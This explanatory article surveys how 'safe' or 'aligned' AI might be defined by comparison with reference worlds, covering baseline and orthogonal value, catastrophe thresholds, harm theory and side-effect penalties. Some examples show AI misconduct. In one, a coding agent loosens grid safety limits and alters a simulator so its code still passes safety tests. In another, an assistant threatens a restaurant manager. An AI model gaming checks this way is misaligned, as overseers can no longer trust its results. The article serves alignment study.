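# Counterfactual baselines for defining safe or aligned AI outcomes

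## Defining safe AI by comparison with a reference world

A counterfactual baseline is a reference world used to judge the results of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as the world as it would have gone without the system or the world in which the system does nothing. Several definitions of "safe" or "aligned" AI rely on comparison with such a baseline. Under these definitions, an AI is safe, roughly, if the world with it is no worse than the reference world, or worse by no more than some allowance. The definitions differ in which reference world they use and how they make the comparison, and some researchers think the comparison is the wrong place to start.

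Neither "safe" nor "aligned" has a settled meaning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition of alignment as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists mostly do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice the definition reduces to "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A system can do exactly what its builders specified and still injure people, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that developers have conflated safety with behaving as intended.

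A definition of safety has to deal with results, and results are good or bad only in comparison with other results. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, researchers usually measure how far a result falls short of the best achievable one, which they call regret. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that regret cannot distinguish a disappointing AI from a damaging one. An AI that cures half the patients it could have cured has a large regret, but its patients are still better off than they would have been without it.

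### Policies, outcomes and values

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Because the world is uncertain, one policy can lead to many different outcomes, and its outcome distribution gives the probability of each. A value function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The policy's expected value is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, and a counterfactual world is the world it describes. A baseline can be a single outcome in that world or a distribution over outcomes, called a reference distribution.

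Marklund and colleagues put this into mathematics by treating an outcome as a trajectory, an endless sequence of states of the world $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ A reward function $r$ scores each state, and the value of the whole trajectory is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later states count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state ten steps further on counts about a third as much.

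Safety is judged by a distribution of outcomes rather than the actual outcome because the actual outcome depends partly on luck. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that harmful outcomes alone cannot show that a system was misaligned. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time would have had good reason to call it aligned. If transformers later did severe damage to society, a test based only on eventual consequences would classify the same system as misaligned. Großmann wants people to fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

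Definitions built on expected values meet much of that demand, because they use the probabilities as they stood before deployment. His other complaint, that a test of consequences leaves the time horizon unclear, is harder to answer. A discount factor formally settles the horizon, but somebody has to choose it, and an AI that does better than its baseline over ten years may do worse over a hundred.

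Outcome alignment is defined by how good the results of running the AI are, while intent alignment is defined by whether the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a discussion on the research website Alignment Forum, draws a similar contrast, and researchers still disagree about which notion should be called simply "alignment". Definitions that use a baseline are definitions of outcome alignment, because two worlds can be compared without knowing what the AI was trying to do.

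### The four choices

In its simplest form, a comparative definition is one inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[v] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v] + m$$

In words, the expected value of the world with the AI must be at least the expected value of the reference world plus a margin $m$. Anyone who proposes such a definition has to choose whose values make up $v$, which world is the reference, how to compare the two distributions (expected value is only one option) and how large $m$ should be.

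**Whose values.** Marklund and colleagues use the preferences of the AI's designer. Others would use those of the user or of everyone the AI affects. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, warns that a system can perform openly and almost perfectly while serving one group at the expense of another. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, calls the party whose judgement counts the "constituency". In Baum's example, Peter asks his AI assistant to book a restaurant table and receives a confirmation email. The assistant may have got the table by threatening the shift manager. Peter, who has seen only the email, rates the outcome highly, but the manager would not. Whoever's values are used, $v$ can penalise the threat only if the description of the outcome includes it.

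Even people who agree on whose values count can disagree about what those values cover. A reader's comment under *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a future in which humans survive and thrive while AIs with legal rights gradually and lawfully come to hold most of the wealth, political power and social status. That future could score very well on a scale of human welfare, but anyone who values human government for its own sake would rate it lower.

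Defining safe AI by comparison with a reference world requires choosing that world, and philosophers face the same problem when they define harm. According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted account is that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Because "without it" doesn't specify what would have happened instead, the paper measures harm against a chosen default action or policy, such as a placebo when asking what a medicine did, or standard clinical practice when asking whether a doctor was negligent. The account has critics, but in an abstract in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh calls counterfactual accounts dominant and says the many objections about special cases have only limited force.

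*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that whether an action counts as harm can depend on the default outcome with which it is compared. In one example, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to react to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt. This left him better off than if the car had driven on, which would have been much worse for both drivers. But Bob insists that he would have swerved clear if the car had alerted him, and compared with that outcome, the car harmed him.

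Their medical case is harder to settle. A system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family argues that the outcome should be compared with what would have happened if a human had made the diagnosis, in which case the patient would probably have lived. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy belong in the comparison. Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of utility but leave that level open, so disputes about harm become disputes about the default. They regard this as a feature, and it does make the disagreement explicit, but a court that adopted the definition would still have to choose the default itself.

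*Positive Alignment* (2026) claims that preventing harm has clearer criteria for success than promoting human flourishing, and that people can broadly agree on those criteria. This is plausible for a list of things a chatbot must not do, but much less plausible in the cases of Bob and the hospital.

The status quo is an ambiguous reference because the present world can be held fixed or allowed to continue. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes a temporal version of the comparison, on which harm means being worse off than before, from a counterfactual version, on which it means being worse off than one would have been. Few philosophers take the temporal version seriously, but Unruh defends it as the more plausible of the two. Non-comparative accounts use no reference world and treat being badly off as itself the harm.

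Comparing average outcomes with those in the reference world, the obvious method, can hide differences that people care about. Richens and colleagues consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs therefore raise survival by 30 percentage points over no treatment, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered on their own, 10% of the total, while the first kills nobody. Richens and colleagues split the gain over the default into expected benefit minus expected harm, which gives 30 minus 0 for the first drug and 40 minus 10 for the second. Making this distinction requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient, because survival figures alone cannot separate the two drugs.

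A margin of zero lets an AI pass by matching the reference world. Someone who distrusts the estimates for either world might want a positive margin as a cushion, while someone who expects every useful machine to cause occasional minor damage would allow a small negative one. Baum treats safety as a matter of degree. He defines a system as sufficiently safe if it shows sufficiently few harmful malfunctions across a sufficiently wide range of foreseeable and intended uses, and he accepts that what counts as sufficient depends on the context. LaCroix similarly asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", a question he leaves more to institutions than to engineers.

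### One AI on a scale of 0 to 100

Suppose people rate the world twenty years after an AI is deployed, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented, and each is an expected value. The world with the AI scores 70. The world as it was on deployment day, held fixed for those twenty years, scores 60. If nobody had deployed the AI, people would have kept improving things themselves, and the world would have scored 75. The best world anyone could have achieved scores 100.

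| Baseline | Baseline's score | AI's result compared with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present world held fixed | 60 | 10 points above | Beneficial |
| Present world continuing to improve | 75 | 5 points below | Harmful |
| Best achievable world | 100 | 30 points below | 30 points short of the best |

The AI is the same in every row. The gap between 60 and 75 is the awkward one because the people in this world would have trouble noticing it. They remember a world at 60, live in one at 70, and have no experience of the 75 they missed.

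Marklund and colleagues calculate the value of a toy world without the AI, a 48-by-48 grid in which human activity tends to move things towards a desirable square. The total is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that is the value of holding the present state fixed forever, and the remaining 3.7 comes from the improvements that humans would still have made. An AI that achieved 6 would be an improvement on the fixed present state but worse than having no AI.

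Falling short of the score of 100 may be a serious loss without being a danger. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* distinguishes the two by allowing that people might avoid or handle the alignment problem "with major loss in access-to-benefits", meaning that they escape the disaster but miss most of what advanced AI could have given them.

The other choices can change the verdict just as easily. A group whom the AI favours might rate the world with the AI at 80 and the improving world at 75, so the AI benefits them under either version of the status quo. An AI that beats the fixed present world by 10 points would fail if the required margin were 15. The figure of 70 might also be the average of a 90% chance of 77 and a 10% chance of 7. Compared with a certain 75, this AI would pass if the rule required only that it probably do better, but fail if the rule compared averages or forbade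 a one-in-ten chance of ruin.

### The main positions

Marklund and colleagues use the world without the AI as their reference. They call its expected value the baseline value and treat it as the threshold below which an AI does damage. Researchers who study side effects use the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, either since it was switched on (the inaction baseline) or in place of its last action (the stepwise inaction baseline). Another group judges or constrains the AI relative to a trusted "base policy", which is often what a human would have done unaided.

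A more political proposal compares a future shaped by AI with one that humans govern. Those who find the status quo too low a bar use the best achievable outcome as the baseline. Defenders of intent alignment would judge an AI by what it is trying to do, without comparing worlds. In policy discussions, some developers and analysts count only marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a world that already contains other AI systems, including rivals' systems.

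## The world without the AI as the threshold of harm

The easiest reference world to describe is the one in which nobody switches the AI on. Marklund and colleagues use the expected value of that world as the line between benefit and harm. They set a second reference value far below it to measure how serious the harm is. They want to define catastrophe, and they argue that the reference points theorists usually pick, the best and worst achievable outcomes, can't be used to do so.

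### Why the best and worst cases make poor yardsticks

Best-case value is what an agent would achieve on average if it knew exactly how the world works, what state the world is in and what its designer wants. Regret is how far an AI falls short of that value, and it can be large even for an AI that does a lot of good. Some theorists, including Fluri and colleagues in a 2025 paper on learned reward functions, divide regret by the distance between the best and worst cases. This normalised regret still doesn't show whether the AI made the world better or worse. Suppose the worst achievable world scores 0, the best 100 and the world with the AI 70. The normalised regret is 0.3 whether the world without the AI would have scored 50 or 90.

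Worst-case value is what an equally knowledgeable agent would achieve if it were trying to do as much harm as possible. The main worry in alignment research, however, is that a capable system will cause a disaster while pursuing a goal that leaves out much of what people care about, not that it will be malicious. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, where the animals fare terribly but much less so than if the people had set out to torture them. On a scale with deliberate torture at the bottom, clearing the forest might look like a middling result.

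Reinforcement learning researchers also commonly define zero as the score of an agent that acts at random. The meaning of this zero depends on the environment. In a building game, a player who presses random buttons hardly changes anything, so the random score is just below the score with no AI. In an environment where random actions do serious damage, a score of zero would correspond to a disastrous outcome.

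### Baseline value and orthogonal value

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the world is in one of a fixed set of states. When the agent takes an action $a$, the transition matrix $P_a$ gives the probability of each possible next state. Marklund and colleagues add a matrix, $P_\emptyset$, which describes how the world changes when nobody has deployed the agent. Its probabilities already include the effects of whatever people would have built, repaired or spoiled without the AI.

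The contemporary state, $S_0$, is the state of the world at the moment when the agent becomes available. If the world then runs on under $P_\emptyset$, it follows a baseline trajectory $H^\emptyset$, and the baseline value is the expected value of that trajectory:

$$V^\emptyset = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^\emptyset)\right]$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward function that captures what the designer really wants, and $r^*_\gamma(H)$ is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory $H$. An AI whose expected value $V$ falls below $V^\emptyset$ does damage.

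A robot that knocks over a vase lowers the world's value below the baseline, but that isn't a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about goals. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, because it has a goal it shouldn't have, but the argument that misaligned AI will disempower humanity requires a much stronger kind of misalignment. A single reference point can't distinguish minor cases from catastrophic ones. Marklund and colleagues raise the same objection to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which uses a single reference policy.

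Their solution, orthogonal value, starts from the observation that the world suits the people who live in it. People have spent a long time arranging it to their liking and would go on doing so. Evolution has also fitted their preferences to the world: they want oxygen, and the air contains it, though no human put it there. Someone who saw only the baseline trajectory could therefore learn a good deal about $r^*$. An orthogonal trajectory $H^\perp$ is one from which nobody could learn anything about $r^*$, because the two are statistically independent. Its expected value is the orthogonal value:

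$$V^\perp = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*_\gamma(H^\perp)\right]$$

Many distributions of trajectories are independent of the designer's preferences, so the definition needs a rule for choosing one. Marklund and colleagues choose the simplest, meaning the one with the shortest program. The program takes the history so far and a candidate next state, and returns the probability of that state. They add that the interpretation still holds if the distribution is very simple but not the simplest.

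With both reference values in place, the definition is short. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \leq \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset,$$

which is the same as

$$V \leq V^\emptyset - \eta\,(V^\emptyset - V^\perp).$$

$\eta$ is a share of the gap between the two reference values, and performance is $\eta$-catastrophic if the AI has lost at least that share. The broken vase is $\eta$-catastrophic only for values of $\eta$ very close to 0. At $\eta = 1$, the AI has lost the whole gap, and the outcome is no better for people than a world with no relation to their wishes. An AI that did even worse, by pursuing exactly what its designer hates, would still count as 1-catastrophic. The scale stops at 1, so the definition doesn't distinguish a world that has lost everything people value from one full of things they detest.

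### Whose uncertainty supplies the probabilities

The expectations in these formulas need a prior, a probability distribution over how the world works, what state it is in and what the designer wants. Many papers use the agent's initial beliefs as the prior. Marklund and colleagues use the beliefs of the designer or a third party instead, because the designer usually builds the agent's prior into it, which makes that prior part of what is being evaluated. An agent built to be confident that its plans will turn out well would have excellent expected performance under its own prior.

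The designer is uncertain partly because she doesn't know all the facts. But she may also know something well and still not have written it down in code, which Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty. For example, fully describing the world's dynamics in Python would take enormous effort, and before she starts she can't say which program she will end up with. Marklund and colleagues assume that her uncertainty about her own preferences is entirely of this kind, so with enough time she could spell out what she wants. This is a strong assumption, and anyone who thinks people partly make up their preferences as they go along will reject it.

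Performance is an average over the designer's uncertainty before she has thought the design through, so it measures the process of producing an agent rather than the particular agent produced. A reckless process can have catastrophic performance even if the agent it produces turns out to be harmless. Because performance is an average, it can also be high despite a small chance of ruin, if the chance of success is large.

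"Unrelated to human preferences" also has a meaning only because $r^*$ is uncertain. If $r^*$ were fixed and known, every trajectory would be statistically independent of it, even one that led to exactly the world the designer wanted, because nothing can be correlated with a constant.

### A worked example on a grid

In the 48-by-48 gridworld of Marklund and colleagues, the edges wrap around, so that a step off the right side arrives at the left. The designer most wants the world to be on one square, $S^+$, and most wants to avoid another, $S^-$. The reward for being on square $s$ is

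$$r^*(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{d_+^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - \exp\left(-\frac{d_-^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_+$ and $d_-$ count the steps from $s$ to $S^+$ and to $S^-$, and $\sigma = 5$. If $S^-$ is far away, the reward is about 1 on $S^+$ itself, 0.61 five steps from it and 0.14 ten steps from it. Around $S^-$ the pattern is the same with a minus sign.

Under the prior, $S^+$ and $S^-$ are equally likely to be anywhere. Past human activity has brought the world fairly near $S^+$. To represent this, the model draws a distance from a binomial distribution with 48 trials and success probability $p = 0.2$ (mean 9.6), and starts the world on a random square within that distance of $S^+$. If nobody deploys the agent, at each step the world stays where it is with probability $q = 0.2$ and otherwise moves one square closer to $S^+$.

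The orthogonal value is exactly 0. A trajectory that contains no information about the two special squares is as likely to pass near one as the other, so the gains and losses cancel. This is true of every trajectory that is independent of $r^*$, so the simplicity rule does not affect the value in this example.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the baseline value is

$$V^\emptyset = \frac{\bar r_0}{1-\gamma} + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(\bar r_{t+1}-\bar r_0) \approx 4.1 + 3.7 = 7.8,$$

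where $\bar r_t$ is the expected reward at step $t$ when nobody deploys the agent.

The 4.1 is the return from past work. The fixed present state yields about 0.41 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.9, an endless constant stream is worth ten times its per-step value. The 3.7 is the return from work people haven't done yet. The threshold for half-catastrophic performance is 3.9, halfway between the baseline value and the orthogonal value.

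| Course of events | Expected value | Share of the gap lost ($\eta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys the agent | 7.8 | 0 |
| The agent loses a tenth of the gap | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| The agent freezes the world in its present state | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| Half-catastrophic threshold | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| A trajectory unrelated to human preferences | 0 | 1 |

An AI that froze the world would destroy nothing people had already made, yet it would come very close to the half-catastrophic threshold. Marklund and colleagues describe catastrophe as the undoing of benefits that people have produced, but their calculation also counts benefits that the AI prevents. How much these prevented benefits count depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma$ very close to 1, nearly all the value lies in the later period when an undisturbed world would have settled on $S^+$, and freezing the world would lose about 57% of the gap.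 People who regard permanent stagnation as a catastrophe will find this result reasonable, but it will seem odd to those who reserve the word for destruction.

The grid also allows much larger losses than gains. The reward never exceeds 1 per step, so no agent could achieve a total above 10. A perfect assistant could add at most 2.2 to the total people would have achieved alone, while an agent that brought the world down to the orthogonal value would reduce that total by 7.8.

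### What simple worlds leave out

Marklund and colleagues admit that a human designer might not recognise any path through the grid as a catastrophe. They turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build with blocks, because people have clearer intuitions about a ruined city. Their game world is 1,000 cells long, wide and high, and each cell holds one of 440 kinds of block, which allows $440^{10^9}$ arrangements. The designer has a particular city in mind, with buildings, parks and paths. She detests some other cities. For instance, she might have a phobia of spiders and regard a city in which every structure resembles a giant spider as worse than no city at all. A human player has been building for a long time, and the designer can now add an AI player to help.

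Their argument begins with the uniform distribution, under which every arrangement of blocks is equally likely at every step. The Python code for it, without the wrapper that all such programs share, is `1/440**10**9`, which is 12 symbols long. Hardly any arrangements contain a sophisticated building or a beautiful park, so a random one almost certainly has neither. A designer who expected a flourishing city and got random blocks would have lost everything that people had built.

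The simplest distribution needs at most 12 symbols, since the uniform one takes 12. A different program of that length would avoid the catastrophe only if it gave a high probability to worlds with good buildings. It would have to describe the buildings, and 12 symbols seem far too few for that. Another fairly short program puts all the probability on a world made entirely of air, which has no city either. Orthogonal value stays well above the worst case for the same reason, because 12 symbols are also too few to describe a city of spiders.

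An orthogonal trajectory only marks a level of value, so an AI need not be able to bring it about. Under the uniform distribution, for example, a billion blocks rearrange themselves at every step, which no player could make happen. The world without the AI is different because the designer can get it by choosing not to deploy.

### Where the definition can break down

The scale works only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. If the baseline value were −5 and the orthogonal value 0, an AI that achieved −2 would improve on the world without it by 3 points but still count as 1-catastrophic, because −2 is less than 0. Marklund and colleagues say the definition is meaningless in such cases. They expect the baseline value to be higher in realistic cases, with exceptions only in contrived ones, such as a world that starts near $S^-$ and whose inhabitants tend to make things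 worse.

Some philosophers hold views on which the exception is less contrived. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists several grounds for denying that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, though his own argument rests on other considerations. One is that our descendants might suffer. Another is that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist doesn't make the world better. A designer who gave enough weight to future suffering could rank an empty world above the continuation of human history. Marklund and colleagues can't say that she is wrong, only that their scale doesn't apply to her, because her preferences are the only standard in their definition.

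A milder problem arises when the gap is positive but narrow. If the baseline value is 1 and the orthogonal value is 0, losing one point counts as a complete catastrophe. In the gridworld, the same loss gives an $\eta$ of about 0.13. Because $\eta$ measures loss as a share of what people had to lose, its values can't be compared directly across environments.

The definition also depends on the choice of programming language, which determines what counts as simplest. Marklund and colleagues expect the result for Minecraft to be the same in all commonly used languages. They concede that someone could construct a language in which the best possible city is the simplest state, and they call such languages pathological. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, point to the same weakness in probability distributions that favour simple functions.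 The choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract counterpart of a programming language, can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small.

The designer's uncertainty seems to offer some protection against a rigged language, which Marklund and colleagues don't mention. To build a language around the best city, one has to know which city is best, and under the prior nobody knows that yet. A language chosen in advance can favour one particular city, but that city will be ideal under only a few of the preferences the designer might have. A rigged language could still make some generally pleasant town very easy to describe, though Python has no built-in command that does this. Most designers would like such a town fairly well, so the orthogonal value would rise towards the baseline value and the gap would shrink.

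The Minecraft argument itself is informal, as Marklund and colleagues say. They judge it very likely that no program of 12 symbols describes a good city, but they don't prove it. What they do prove is a limit on how much probability a simple distribution can put on a complicated state. Write $C(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces a state $x$, $C(p)$ for the length of the shortest program for a distribution $p$, and $|\Sigma|$ for the number of different symbols in the language. Then, with logarithms to base $|\Sigma|$,

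$$p(x) \leq |\Sigma|^{-\left(C(x)\, -\, C(p)\, -\, 2\log C(p)\, -\, c\right)}.$$

Each extra symbol needed to describe a state divides the upper limit on that state's probability by $|\Sigma|$. In a language with 100 symbols, two extra symbols divide the limit by 10,000.

This supports the argument but doesn't complete it. The constant $c$ depends on the language and could be large. More importantly, the limit applies to complicated states, so the argument also depends on desirable states being complicated. A player who wanted only a perfectly flat plain would want something very simple. Marklund and colleagues call their formal results directional and leave open whether there is a deeper reason why very simple states are unlikely to be desirable.

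Finally, the definition scores every outcome by one designer's preferences. Suppose a second person has built a village beside the designer's city, and the AI flattens it to make room for a park. If the designer doesn't care about the village, the AI has beaten the baseline value and counts as beneficial, even though the neighbour has lost everything. One could calculate a separate baseline value, orthogonal value and $\eta$ for each person, but the definition has no rule for combining them. The omission looks deliberate, because Marklund and colleagues thank the students of Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* in their acknowledgements, and that course lists conflicting preferences among humans as one of the problems it doesn't address. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but "catastrophic" here means "catastrophic from the designer's point of view", and someone who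 quotes a result about catastrophic performance could easily forget that qualification.

### An earlier threshold, measured in bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three authors, shows what reference values of this kind are useful for. It examines how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable AI about her preferences before she could safely let it pursue them. In one example, a coding agent works on software for an energy grid and tries to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. These changes make outages rarer but a catastrophic blackout more likely. A designer can rule out either trick once she has seen it, but there are too many possible tricks to list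 in advance.

The upper reference value in this work is contemporary value, $V_0$, the most that an agent can expect to achieve with a policy chosen without any information about its particular environment or its designer's preferences. The lower one is primordial value, $\overline{V}$, which is what a capable agent achieves by optimising a reward function that carries no information about those preferences. A safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies somewhere between them. If an AI's performance is to reach the threshold, the reward function $\hat r$ that the designer writes down must carry at least this much information about the true one:

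$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is a number of bits. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the attainability of an outcome $o$, meaning the average probability, across environments, that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried. $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation that goes with primordial value. $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The fraction in front grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about, because the designer then has to supply a long list of safe alternatives in case the first choices prove impossible.

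Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance. The coin term is then about 2.3 bits, so the designer has to convey at least 2.3 million bits. For the coding agent, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests a far larger amount, with perhaps terabytes needed to specify a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify.

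The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning how bad one blackout is gives the agent no information about how bad another would be. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and the authors argue that the number of groups a designer would have to cover could be just as large. Real preferences have much more pattern than this, so the result is less informative about an AI that can infer most of what people want from a few examples. The authors leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

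A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, uses contemporary value, $V_0$, as the threshold above which an AI is worth having. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer conveys, the agent can beat $V_0$ with some reward function and some limited amount of optimisation pressure. It does this by staying close to those uninformed policies and using the reward function only to favour the better ones.

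Contemporary value is closely related to baseline value, but its lower reference is of a different kind. Marklund and colleagues say that an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* used the value of a maximally competent agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They dropped it because its validity depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. In some environments such an agent might do little harm, and the "catastrophic" level would then be tolerable. Orthogonal value sets the level without predicting how an AI would behave. Whether an AI with an unrelated goal would make the world that bad must then be proved or disproved, because the definition doesn't settle it.

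### A fixed level of value instead

Cross and colleagues also use the term "$\eta$-catastrophic", but their $\eta$ is a level of human value. A function $f$ gives the value that humans assign to each state of the world, and $\eta$ can be any number from the lowest of these values up to, but not including, the highest. The agent has its own value function $g$. They call $g$ $\eta$-catastrophic if expected human value ends up at or below $\eta$ as the agent's optimising power grows without limit, for any initial probabilities and any method of optimisation. A lower $\eta$ is therefore worse, the reverse of Marklund and colleagues' usage. Full catastrophe means the worst possible state, a standard that Marklund and colleagues reject because they see it as describing malice.

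Cross and colleagues use a railway example to show that disagreement about a single outcome can lead to catastrophe. An agent controls two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. Humans give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train turns, and 0 to the setting in which both turn and collide. The agent gives the same values to the first three settings but rates the crash at 1.0, so it will choose the crash if it is powerful enough. They prove more generally that in a finite world where no state is perfect in human eyes, a test that tolerates disagreement about even one state can let through a fully catastrophic value function. In their continuous model, no test of this type is strict enough, because the agent's values can match human values almost everywhere but have a thin spike at the worst point. They stress that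 they have shown only that such value functions exist and can't say how likely training is to produce one.

A train crash is clearly bad, even without a baseline. The restaurant example from Cross and colleagues is less clear. An agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but it trades them off differently and may give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. This would be a disaster for a thriving restaurant, but it might be an improvement for one that was about to close. Cross and colleagues don't say how to set the level of $\eta$.

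The baseline and orthogonal values could fill that gap. If $f$ is a known function that scores whole trajectories, a designer could set Cross and colleagues' $\eta$ at the baseline value, or at a point halfway down to the orthogonal value, such as 3.9 in the gridworld. She could then use theorems like theirs to determine when an agent that does that much damage could pass her tests.

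## Doing nothing as the baseline for side effects

Researchers who study side effects start with harms as small as a broken vase, which would hardly count on a scale built to measure catastrophes. They hold that a safe AI changes little in the world beyond what its task requires, and they usually measure change against a world in which the AI does nothing.

Their reason is that designers can describe a task far more easily than they can list everything the AI should leave alone. Rewarding a robot for carrying a box across a room is simple, but nobody can write out everything it must not break, spill or block on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, connect this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action does not change. Instead of a list, they use a general penalty.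 At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action $a_t$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance matters. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Walking through a vase saves only a few steps, so the penalty is enough to send the agent the long way round.

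Marklund and colleagues use their baseline value as a threshold, and an AI may rise as far above it as it can. A side-effect penalty constrains change itself, and many versions penalize good and bad changes alike. If an AI built to filter spam also cured a disease, it would be far above the baseline value, but such a penalty would count the cure against it.

One reason to accept that drawback, according to Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), is that people probably agree more about how big a change is than about whether it is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland high-impact. Overestimating impact also does fairly little harm, because the AI just gets less done.

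### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out an early version of the idea for very powerful systems. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the internet. They give the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact and $\mu$ is its weight. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no success at the task could pay for unlimited disruption.

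"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses the world in which the AI is never switched on as its baseline. To give that world a definite probability, the setup assumes that the signal to switch on the AI travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of being interrupted. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$.

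Taken literally, no AI could meet this standard, because every action moves atoms and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values that these variables take in world $w$, one possible penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|.$$

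An AI's impact can be measured as the largest change that switching it on makes to the probability of any list of values for a set of variables describing the world. The individual variables don't need to be important. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing a great many of them.

Using probabilities also avoids penalizing accidents that nobody could foresee. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then swings a very close election. The outcome is important, but many other small things could have tipped it, so they don't want to count the choice of breakfast as high impact.

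A low-impact AI may also be useless. If asked to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, it would not do so, because saving the Earth is an enormous change. Armstrong and Levinstein propose avoiding this problem with two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice computes one coordinate and considers only worlds in which Bob is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so her answer has little impact. Bob does the same with the other coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid when both coordinates are used. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

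A more general problem is that the obvious way to choose the weight $\mu$ may be unsafe. That procedure is to start with $\mu$ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the AI past the useful range into a dangerous one. There may be no useful range at all, since news that the AI had done anything could itself affect policy and later research.

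### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

Later researchers studied the problem in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, where they could observe how a penalty affected an agent's behavior. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues separated the baseline from the deviation measure, and a revised version of their paper compares three baselines.

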